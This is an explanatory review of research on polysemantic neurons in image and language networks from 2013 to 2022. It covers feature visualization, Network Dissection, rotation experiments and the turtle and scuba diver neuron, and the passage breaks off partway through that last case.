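# How researchers read neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, 2013 to 2022

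## Neurons, what excites them, and four ways to read a mixed response

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs are mostly right. Because no programmer writes the rules, anyone who wants to know how the network works has to look inside it. The obvious place to start is the neuron, the smallest element of a layer. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Others respond strongly to seemingly unrelated things, and the best-known one responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

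Mixed neurons make it hard to explain a network piece by piece. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes mixed neurons as a recurring obstacle. The leading explanation today is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues named it in 2020, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed it into a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tested it on small networks. Researchers had been explaining mixed neurons in other ways since at least 2013.

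### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron (or unit) takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result, a, is a single number called the neuron's activation. Saying that a neuron "fires" or "responds" means only that this number is high.

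Networks for images are usually convolutional: they apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so that one set of weights produces a whole grid of numbers. Researchers call such a grid a channel and generally treat it as one neuron, since it looks for the same pattern everywhere. For a sense of scale, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, worked on a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier, whose third layer has 384 channels. Two of its later layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the last has 1,000, one for every category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only in that last layer did people decide in advance what each neuron should stand for. The neurons in between, the hidden ones, acquire whatever role training gives them. The most famous mixed neurons sit in the hidden layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet,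 whose layers have names such as mixed4e. (The "mixed" there is part of the layer's name and no comment on its neurons.)

The activations in a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. If layers only multiplied and added, any suitable remixing of the neurons would work just as well for the next layer, and there would be no reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. ReLU changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis, and they say it encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

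A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head, but the term is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as any property that people can understand, which excludes properties a network might discover before people do. They tentatively settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. Every claim that a neuron responds to "two features" therefore depends on what counts as one feature.

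### Two ways to find what excites a neuron

One method is to run a large set of real images through the network, sort them by how strongly they excite the neuron, and look at the top of the list. The images at the top are the neuron's dataset examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the procedure formally:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in a held-out set

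Here φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces, and eᵢ is a list with a one in position i and zeros everywhere else, so the product in angle brackets is the activation of neuron i. "Held-out" means that the network did not see these images in training. If eᵢ is replaced with any other direction v, the same formula finds the images that excite a combination of neurons, which lets researchers compare neurons with other directions on equal terms.

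Dataset examples show which real inputs excite a neuron and how varied those inputs are. Examples below the very top of the list may also show the neuron's secondary responses. However, dataset examples cannot separate the feature that excites a neuron from features that usually appear with it. If every image at the top shows a dog on grass, the neuron may be responding to the dog, the grass, or a texture that the two share.

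Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, gets around this by making an image instead of finding one. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, with the notation simplified, it looks for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ], over all possible images x

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one. The procedure starts from random pixels. Backpropagation, the same calculation that trains the network, gives for each pixel the change of colour that would raise the activation. The program makes a small change, recalculates, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more or because the penalty favoured it, which makes this causal evidence of a kind that dataset examples cannot supply.

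The penalty is necessary. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows that without it, optimization produces an image full of noise and fine nonsensical patterns to which the neuron responds very strongly. Part of the noise seems to come from the steps that shrink the network's grids from layer to layer, which create checkerboard patterns in the calculated changes. Nguyen and colleagues countered the noise by smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels and by jittering the image, shifting it slightly during optimization so that a pattern had to excite the neuron in more than one place. Every such remedy has a drawback. Smoothing suppresses real edges along with the noise. A penalty learned from real photographs yields much more convincing pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the neuron and which from the penalty.

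Activation maximization also tends to produce one picture per neuron. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by Erhan and colleagues that different random starting images usually led to the same final image. A neuron that prefers several kinds of input will then look as if it prefers one, or its picture will jumble several together. *Feature Visualization* gives an example of how this misleads. The plain optimized image for one neuron in layer mixed4a suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. When the optimization had to produce several different images, some had no eyes at all and one had upward curves. The neuron was responding mostly to fur, which these images and the neuron's dataset examples showed better together than either would have alone. The dataset examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

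### Facets

Nguyen and colleagues called each distinct kind of input that excites a neuron a facet, and a neuron with several facets multifaceted. Their standard example is the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond to rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. One neuron responds to all these dissimilar images because the network was trained to give them the same label. Hidden neurons can be multifaceted for equally good reasons. Olah and colleagues traced a group of neurons in InceptionV1 in which separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later neuron responds to either.

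A polysemantic neuron is one whose facets are unrelated. The glossary in *Zoom In* treats it as a special case of the multifaceted neuron, alongside "real" multifaceted features such as a dog head that can face either way. The opposite of a polysemantic neuron is a pure neuron, which responds to a single underlying property and which later authors call monosemantic. A neuron can therefore be both multifaceted and pure, as the dog head detector is.

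A row of dissimilar images is therefore not enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic. Someone has to judge that the images have nothing relevant in common, and most of the disagreement starts with that judgement.

### Four readings

Researchers have explained a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as noise, as abstraction, as a sign that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and as compression. These four categories are this report's, not the researchers' own, and few researchers held only one of the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, offered two explanations for a hidden neuron that seemed to combine turtles and scuba divers, and added that both might be true. The four explanations predict different things, but a list of the images that activate a neuron most is not enough to decide between them.

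On the noise reading, the second kind of response is an accident of the network or of the method. It should then be much weaker than the main response, disappear when the method improves, or contribute nothing to the network's performance. Nguyen and colleagues were considering the method when they wondered whether sorting the images more finely would have put turtles and divers in separate groups. Researchers can test whether a response contributes through ablation, which means deleting or silencing a neuron and measuring what the network loses, as in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). If the network got worse at recognizing cars after the deletion, it would be hard to dismiss the neuron's response to cars as noise. The absence of a loss is weaker evidence, since other neurons may carry the same information.

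On the abstraction reading, the inputs share a property that the observer has failed to see. The turtle and diver neuron, for example, might detect "something underwater". But with a little ingenuity, people can find a common property for almost any two things. Cat eyes and headlights are both pairs of shiny discs. The reading has content only because it predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs. If pairs of shiny discs excite the neuron, so should owls' eyes and two coins on a dark table. A coral reef with no animals in it would be a fair test for "something underwater". Failing such a test counts against the proposed property but does not rule out others, and Elhage and colleagues allow that a network might represent properties that people do not yet understand.

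According to the wrong-unit reading, the network represents cats and cars separately, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a cat produces activations of 2 in neuron A and 1 in neuron B, while a car produces 1 in A and 2 in B. Both neurons are mixed, but the combination 2A − B is 3 for a cat and 0 for a car, and 2B − A is 0 for a cat and 3 for a car. For a picture with both, each combination is 3, so both can still be detected. If this reading is right, some other set of directions, no more numerous than the neurons, is pure, meaning that each direction responds to only one kind of input. In the tidiest case, each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) states that this is possible when there are no more features than neurons.

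Compression begins when that condition fails. If we add boats to the example, and a boat produces 3 in both neurons, there are three features and only two neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that the features cannot each have a neuron, so some neurons must be mixed. The next layer can still tell the three apart if it uses ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. A − B is then 1 for cats and 0 for the others, B − A is 1 for cars and 0 for the others, and A + B − 3 is 3 for boats and 0 for the others. But a picture with both a cat and a car also produces 3 in both neurons, so the next layer will register a boat.

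The compression reading therefore predicts that the network has more features than neurons, and that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together in the world. If cats and cars appeared in the same picture all the time, the errors from sharing a neuron would outweigh the saving in neurons. The wrong-unit reading doesn't require such features to occur together rarely, so the best way to tell the two readings apart is to count the features and check how often those that share a neuron occur together. This is difficult in practice because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network.

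### From 2013 to 2022

The idea that units might share the work of representing features predates all of these cases. In the early 1980s, Hinton asked in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* how a network could encode many features without a separate unit for each. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) showed that broadly tuned, shared units reduce the number of units needed only when few features are present at once. After 2013, researchers began to find such units in large trained networks, often while looking for something else. Black and colleagues credit the 2016 and 2017 works in the list below as perhaps the first to identify polysemantic neurons explicitly in image classifiers.

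- **December 2013.** Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions, found both equally easy to interpret, and concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole.
- **February 2016.** Nguyen and colleagues published a method for drawing a neuron's facets separately, and came across the turtle and scuba diver neuron.
- **November 2017.** *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reported that randomly rotating a layer's axes makes them less interpretable, which told against the 2013 result. In the same month *Feature Visualization* presented the cat and car neuron.
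- **June 2018.** *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* took up the question of what a single neuron contributes to classification.
- **March 2020.** Olah and colleagues described a car detector that the next layer of InceptionV1 spreads over neurons mainly concerned with dogs, and named the phenomenon superposition. From the same year other researchers began to count mixed neurons.
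- **2021.** Goh and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with text.
- **September 2022.** Elhage and colleagues showed superposition arising in small networks that they had built for the purpose, and worked out when it does and does not occur.

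## Single neurons compared with random directions, 2013 to 2017

Before 2013, researchers often studied what an image network had learned by finding the images that activated each neuron most strongly, then giving the neuron a name. This method assumes that individual neurons are the right units to study. Szegedy and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper now better known for also showing that imperceptible changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it.

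### The 2013 test

The test runs the search for dataset examples twice, once for a neuron in a late layer and once for a random direction, which gives every neuron in that layer a random weight. With three neurons A, B and C, the direction might be 0.4A − 1.1B + 0.7C, and there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. Szegedy and colleagues put the top few images from each search in a row and compared the two kinds of row by eye.

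Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the images selected for a neuron shared strokes or loops, and so did those selected for a random direction. In AlexNet, the images for one neuron showed white flowers, and those for one random direction showed white dogs. The researchers found no difference in how meaningful the two kinds of selection looked.

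If each neuron stood for one thing, a random direction would add up hundreds of unrelated things, with flowers counting for 0.4, wheels for −1.1 and so on, and the images with the highest totals should have little in common. Since the rows were coherent, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer's whole space of activations carries the meaning and that individual neurons have no special status. The wrong-unit reading of mixed neurons in modern image classifiers began with this conclusion. If a neuron is just one direction among countless others, there is no reason to expect it to respond to only one thing, so a response to both cats and cars needs no special explanation.

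However, the result leaves unclear why some neurons look mixed. If nearly every direction looks coherent, nearly every neuron should too. Yet one of the digit neurons already looked mixed, as Szegedy and colleagues described it as sensitive to a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom. They described one of the random directions similarly, as sensitive to a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom.

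### How much a row of images can show

The comparison had no control to show how much meaning people would find in a row of images picked at random. Slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, raised this question and cited an experiment in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. The slides also presented the 2013 finding as support for an idea from the era of Hinton's early work, that a network represents "white flower" across many units rather than in a single cell.

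Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the missing control on a language model. BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each one as a neuron. They collected these numbers for 624,712 sentences from four sources. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%).

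The patterns that Szegedy and colleagues saw were therefore probably real, in the sense that the images at the top of a list resemble each other more than random images do. But one person's impression is weak evidence of a pattern. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, which had none by design, and in 11 of those sets the other annotator saw none.

Even when a direction's top examples share a real pattern, the direction may not represent that pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed much of the effect to the geometry of activation space, where sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and similar in content, even if the direction means nothing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that in this setting a convincing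 description cannot be used to distinguish a neuron from a random direction. It adds that several automated scores are also nearly the same for learned directions as for random ones.

The same geometry can make a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs seem to respond to only one kind. When Bolukbasi and colleagues searched questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date, and those from novels were sentences about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only the Quora questions would have called it a song neuron. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources they searched.

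### Scoring every neuron against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a calculation. They first merged several existing collections into a set of 63,305 images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts the labels cover individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

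A convolutional neuron's grid of activations shows where in the picture it responds. For each neuron k, Bau and colleagues set a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

They enlarged the grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the activation was above the threshold. If M is the marked region and L is the region labelled with a concept, the overlap score, called intersection over union or IoU, is

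IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels and the sums run over the images. The top counts pixels that are both marked and labelled, and the bottom counts pixels that are either. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both regions. The score is then 400 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 400), or about 0.11. Both missing dogs and marking other things lower it.

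Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If a neuron passed for several concepts, they kept only the best one. They noted that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. They measured a whole layer by the number of different concepts with at least one detector, which they called unique detectors. This number can be much lower than the total number of detectors because several neurons often detect the same concept. In one layer of 256 neurons, 81 detected objects, but they covered only 40 kinds of object.

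To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the 15 image patches that excited a neuron most and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of phrases written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are therefore fairly reliable for the objects and parts found in late layers but unreliable for the simple patterns found in early layers.

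### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues could count detectors, so they could repeat the 2013 comparison without judging rows of images. If concepts appear in most directions, replacing all of a layer's neurons with random directions should change which concepts have detectors but not how many. If training lines concepts up with neurons, the replacement should reduce that number.

They made the replacement by rotating the layer. With two neurons A and B, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. Each new axis is an even mixture of the old neurons, but nothing is lost, since turning back by 45 degrees recovers A and B exactly. The distances between images in the space of activations also stay the same. With 256 neurons, the rotation is a 256-by-256 matrix Q, which turns the layer's activations f(x) into Qf(x). If g is the rest of the network, applying the reverse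 rotation Qᵀ before g leaves the output unchanged:

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to conv5 of an AlexNet that classifies photographs of places. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation increased. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the paper, the researchers applied the full rotation ten times to each of two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the places network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

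The extended version also shows that a network can work about as well with the rotated layer. The researchers froze the lower part of a network with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper part. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it. A later study, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), also found that the choice of axes matters but that no single set is necessary for the same accuracy. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a network's neurons are interpretable.

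The extended version compares the best detectors of the same concepts before and after rotation. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score across the whole dataset was lower than the neuron's. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at the top images, found no difference between neurons and random directions in 2013.

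*Feature Visualization* tried to reconcile the two findings. In its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This fits the rotation test, where a fifth as many concepts had a detector after the rotation. But the article reports no count of its own, and the random directions it shows were hand-picked for being interpretable. Its authors added that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

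### Why neurons do better than random directions

The most likely reason is ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so treats neurons differently from other directions. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which ways of recombining a layer's neurons can be moved from before ReLU to after it without changing what the network computes. Swapping two neurons or multiplying one by a positive number works, but rotation generally does not. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and −1 before ReLU for one image, and 3 and −2 for another. ReLU turns both pairs into 3 and 0. Adding the two values before ReLU gives 2 for the first image and 1 for the second, and no way of recombining 3 and 0 afterwards can produce both results.

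Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on a more modern classifier, ResNet-50. The share of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. When they trained a version of ResNet-50 without ReLU at the point where they measured, the share no longer fell. In ConvNeXt, which also has no such function at that point, the number of interpretable units rose with rotation. Both networks had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so the number had less room to fall, but this does not easily explain an increase. BERT's final layer also has no ReLU or similar function at its output, which may be why neurons and random directions scored almost the same there.

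*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence about the cause. Its experiments used new activation functions that favour directions other than those of individual neurons. After training, the activations clustered around the favoured directions rather than the neurons. If the activation function determines which directions are special, neurons are special only because the usual functions act on each neuron separately.

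Even with ReLU, the degree of alignment varies. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, accuracy barely changed (50.5%, against about 50.0%) but the number of detectors dropped sharply. They suspected that rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but did not test this. If neurons are not arbitrary, separately trained networks should end up with similar ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the neurons of separately trained image networks match better than chance. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found the same for language models, although the best alternative axes matched better than the neurons did.

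### What follows for a neuron that looks mixed

The rotation test rules out the broad claim of 2013, that any direction in a layer is as meaningful as a neuron, at least for image classifiers with ReLU. It does not show that neurons are the best directions, because it compares them only with random ones. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically only about 1/16. If the network represented cats and cars along two pure directions at an angle to its neurons, a random rotation would almost certainly miss them. The wrong-unit reading therefore remains possible in a narrower form, in which a few particular directions are purer than the neurons and researchers have to find them.

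Later searches suggest that such directions exist. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used standard algorithms to propose directions in image networks, scored how interpretable they were, and found some that scored higher than individual neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that the activations for a concept lie much closer to directions chosen for that concept than to the directions of neurons. Bau and colleagues had expected the hidden layers to spread some concepts over several neurons, and described what they found as a partial separation of concepts.

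The finding that training tends to line concepts up with neurons gives researchers more reason to ask why a given neuron responds to two things. If neurons matched concepts no better than random directions do, mixed responses would be normal. Network Dissection was poorly suited to answering this question because it gave each neuron at most one label. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, and cats and cars each cover 3,000 pixels. Its score is 500/3,500, or about 0.14, for both concepts. That is more than three times the cut-off, so the neuron counts as a detector for one of them, and the results omit its response to the other. A neuron with only 160 of its 1,000 marked pixels on cats would also pass. The number of detectors therefore doesn't show how many neurons respond to only one concept. Researchers didn't begin scoring neurons against combinations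 of labels, such as "cat or car", until 2020.

A neuron also scores badly if it responds to a recognizable concept that Broden has no label for. Missing labels are unlikely to explain the 80% fall, since the same labels were used before and after the rotation. They could explain it only if random directions matched unlabelled concepts more often than neurons do. Missing labels matter much more when judging a single neuron. People looking at one AlexNet neuron called it a detector of windows, while the closest label was "chequered", and a neuron that responds to chequered patterns may well respond to windows and tablecloths without mixing unrelated concepts. Bau and colleagues also found a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They described both as generalizations of a concept, which is the abstraction reading. This is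 easy to accept for horses and dogs, since both are four-legged animals. It could also be right for the ellipsoids and jets, since a white fuselage is roughly an ellipsoid, but the overlap score cannot distinguish such a generalization from two unrelated responses.

Another experiment in the 2017 paper is relevant to compression, although Bau and colleagues did not interpret it that way. They tripled the number of neurons in AlexNet's conv5, from 256 to 768, and removed the large layers that normally follow it. Accuracy stayed about the same, but many more concepts had their own detectors. This would be expected if concepts had been sharing neurons for lack of room, but the wider layer might also have represented concepts that the narrower one left out. Widening the layer to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggested that AlexNet might have reached the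 limit of its ability to separate concepts, or that classifying scenes might not require more.

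## Multifaceted feature visualization and the turtle and scuba diver neuron, 2016

Network Dissection gave each neuron at most one label. A year earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had assumed that many neurons respond to several kinds of input, and had written an algorithm to draw each kind separately. The algorithm worked well on the network's output neurons, whose meanings people had fixed in advance. But on some hidden neurons it produced hybrids, including a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the researchers could not determine what those neurons detect.

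### A face neuron and a dog neuron

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presented a program that displays the activations of every neuron while a network processes live webcam video. The network was a close copy of AlexNet. Researchers can move an object, cover part of it or swap it for something else, and immediately see whether the activation changes.

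Neuron 151 in conv5, the last convolutional layer, responded to faces. ImageNet has no category for faces, but many of its photographs contain them, and Yosinski and colleagues thought the network had learned to detect them because they help it recognize other things. The nine training images that excited the neuron most all showed human faces. It also fired for the faces of a cat and of lions, and kept firing when the size, pose or lighting changed. These are all faces, so the neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic. In the workshop version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues compare such neurons to the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain, which responds to pictures of the actress and to her printed name.

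Neuron 2 in the same layer is harder to explain. It responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images contained no flowers. But it also responded to the flowers when the researchers showed the network a cat on a flowered blanket, and the images that activation maximization produced for it partly reflected this. Yosinski and colleagues used the example to warn against relying on the top nine images, but did not ask why one neuron would respond to both dog faces and flowers. A response to one blanket is weak evidence, but if the neuron responds to flowers in general, it is an example of a mixed neuron published before the turtle and scuba diver neuron.

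Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neurons in the later convolutional layers often represent natural parts of things, such as wheels and faces, but that some do not, and that a network may divide up the world differently from people. They also noticed that the images they generated became much more varied from conv5 to the next layer, fc6. Each neuron in fc6, a fully connected layer, receives the whole output of the previous layer and produces a single number, so there is no grid of activations to show which part of the picture it responds to. The hybrids of 2016 came from fc6 and the layer after it, fc7.

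### Separate styles within a category

Other researchers had already tried to draw the facets of output neurons separately. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, started from the observation that activation maximization for a category such as "pool table" gives a composite, with parts in different styles scattered over the picture. They traced this to the way in which the optimization works out how to change each pixel. The calculation runs backwards through the fully connected layers, and neurons that ReLU has set to zero block it. In simplified notation, the change for each pixel is

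∂a/∂x = w₈ · m₇ · W₇ · m₆ · W₆ · m₅ · (the convolutional layers)

where the w's and W's are weights and each m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on. Wei and colleagues set some of the ones and zeros themselves. They grouped a category's training images by their activations in fc7, noted which neurons were on for one group, and let the optimization use only those. The result was a picture in one style. They produced two distinct styles each for "orange" and "pool table".

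Wei and colleagues also switched off a random half of the neurons in fc6 and fc7. The choice of neurons changed the style of the resulting image, and it did so more than the choice of random starting image. They took this to mean that groups of neurons, rather than single ones, hold what the network has learned about variety within a category. This was an early form of the wrong-unit reading, although they applied it to styles of one object rather than to unrelated things.

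Nguyen and colleagues described this as the first method they knew of for visualizing a neuron's facets separately, but objected that it had shown only two facets per output neuron and had no systematic way of finding the rest.

### One starting image for each facet

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that activation maximization usually starts from random pixels. These favour no facet over another, so one corner of the picture might develop into a piece of red pepper and another into a piece of green. The team therefore started the optimization from an image that already had the rough colours and layout of one facet, and repeated the process for each of the others.

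They used CaffeNet, the variant of AlexNet described earlier. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", they took all of the roughly 1,300 training images in that category and followed six steps:

1. Run each image through the network and record its 4,096 activations in fc7. This list is the image's code. Two photographs of green peppers may have few pixels in common and still have similar codes.
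2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the codes vary most and discards the rest.
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that arranges the images on a plane so that those with similar codes end up close together.
4. Divide the points on the plane into k = 10 clusters with k-means. This method places ten centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle.
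5. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel. The result is a blurry picture with the typical colours of that cluster.
6. Run activation maximization from this blurry picture.

If y is an image's position on the plane and c is the centre of its cluster, the fourth step looks for the clusters that make the total squared distance as small as possible:

minimize Σ ‖y − c‖², summed over all the images

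The fifth step gives the starting image x₀ = (x₁ + … + x₁₅)/15. Nguyen and colleagues also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 and 200 images, and found that 15 worked best.

In this version, only the last step uses the neuron. The images are clustered by their activations across the whole fc7 layer, so two clusters may differ in ways that don't affect the neuron. The optimization is supposed to correct for this, since anything that doesn't affect the neuron should gradually fade from the pictures.

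To test how much the starting image controls the result, the researchers blended pairs of photographs from different clusters of the same category in a series of steps and started the optimization from each blend. The result was usually one facet or the other, rather than the hybrid expected if the optimization only sharpened its starting image. For "ostrich", the pictures showed either large heads against a blue sky or whole birds on a grassy plain. The number of ostriches and other details changed even when the starting image was a single real photograph. The starting image therefore tends to determine the type of image produced, but the optimization redraws the content.

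The method did not always recover the facet it started from. When Nguyen and colleagues began with a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the optimization produced a whole one. They offered three possible reasons: whole and stuffed peppers share the same shiny skin and colours, the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training images that most starting points lead to them. If the first or third reason is right, the neuron could respond to stuffed peppers even though none of the generated images shows one.

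The starting image can also leave traces that have little to do with the neuron. Starting from an average of milk can photographs with a blurry brown surface produced a picture of a milk can on a table. The neuron may respond to tables, which often appear under milk cans, or the optimization may have made a table out of a brown patch. For the "fishing reel" neuron, some starting images led to pictures with extra fish instead of reels.

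### Neurons with a known meaning

For the "bell pepper" neuron, the pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. The "movie theater" neuron had facets for rows of seats inside the theater and for the front of the building by day and by night. The "bow tie" neuron had a facet for cats wearing bow ties.

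The "grocery store" neuron shows that a facet can look unrelated to a neuron's meaning when seen alone. Two of its pictures resembled piles of fruit, and CaffeNet gave them higher scores as custard apples and figs than as a grocery store. These scores make some sense because some training photographs labeled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes. The usual accuracy measure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five, so the network can do well by giving such photographs high scores for both the produce and the store.

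Output neurons can also respond to images outside their category. The "ostrich" neuron, for example, fired strongly for leopards and lizards. The nine validation images that most excited an output neuron usually included at least one from the wrong category, even though the 50,000 validation images, which the network had not trained on, include 50 from each category. When Nguyen and colleagues started the optimization for the ostrich neuron from an average of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still produced an ostrich.

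This neuron is a useful comparison for hidden neurons because its purpose is known. It fires for lizards but doesn't represent them, since it was trained to respond to ostriches and nothing else. A list of images that activate a neuron can therefore include many that activate it in error.

### More facets in higher layers

Hidden neurons have no category to take images from, so the researchers ran the whole validation set through the network and kept the 1,000 images, or 2%, that activated each neuron most. They then followed the same steps, taking the codes from the neuron's own layer. For convolutional neurons, they replaced whole images with patches no larger than the area that affects the neuron. The code for a patch was the list of all the layer's activations at one position.

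Nguyen and colleagues noticed no difference between the facets of neurons in conv1 and conv2. From conv3 upwards the facets became more distinct. They differed at first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of scene, such as a close-up of one ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches far away. The researchers connected this with the tendency of higher layers to ignore increasingly large changes in the image. A neuron that detects an ostrich from any distance must respond to pictures that look very different.

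These impressions come from four facets per neuron, and the researchers picked the neurons by hand to show variety. Later work supports the direction of the trend. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored all the neurons in layer3 and layer4 of another image network. The median polysemanticity score in layer4, the later of the two, was higher than three-quarters of the scores in layer3. The most polysemantic neurons in layer3 responded to textures and simple patterns, while those in layer4 responded to complex parts of objects. The 2025 study explains the increase as compression, with later layers representing complex concepts in fewer neurons. The 2016 explanation was instead that higher layers ignore more changes in the image. If that is all they do, their neurons should have more facets, but the facets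 should still belong together.

### The turtle and the scuba diver

Nguyen and colleagues reported that neurons in the hidden fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, often seemed to combine very different concepts. They believed nobody had reported this before. Neuron 22 in fc6, for example, produced a picture that looked like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 validation images that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The clusters from its top 1,000 images included bells, human faces and trucks.

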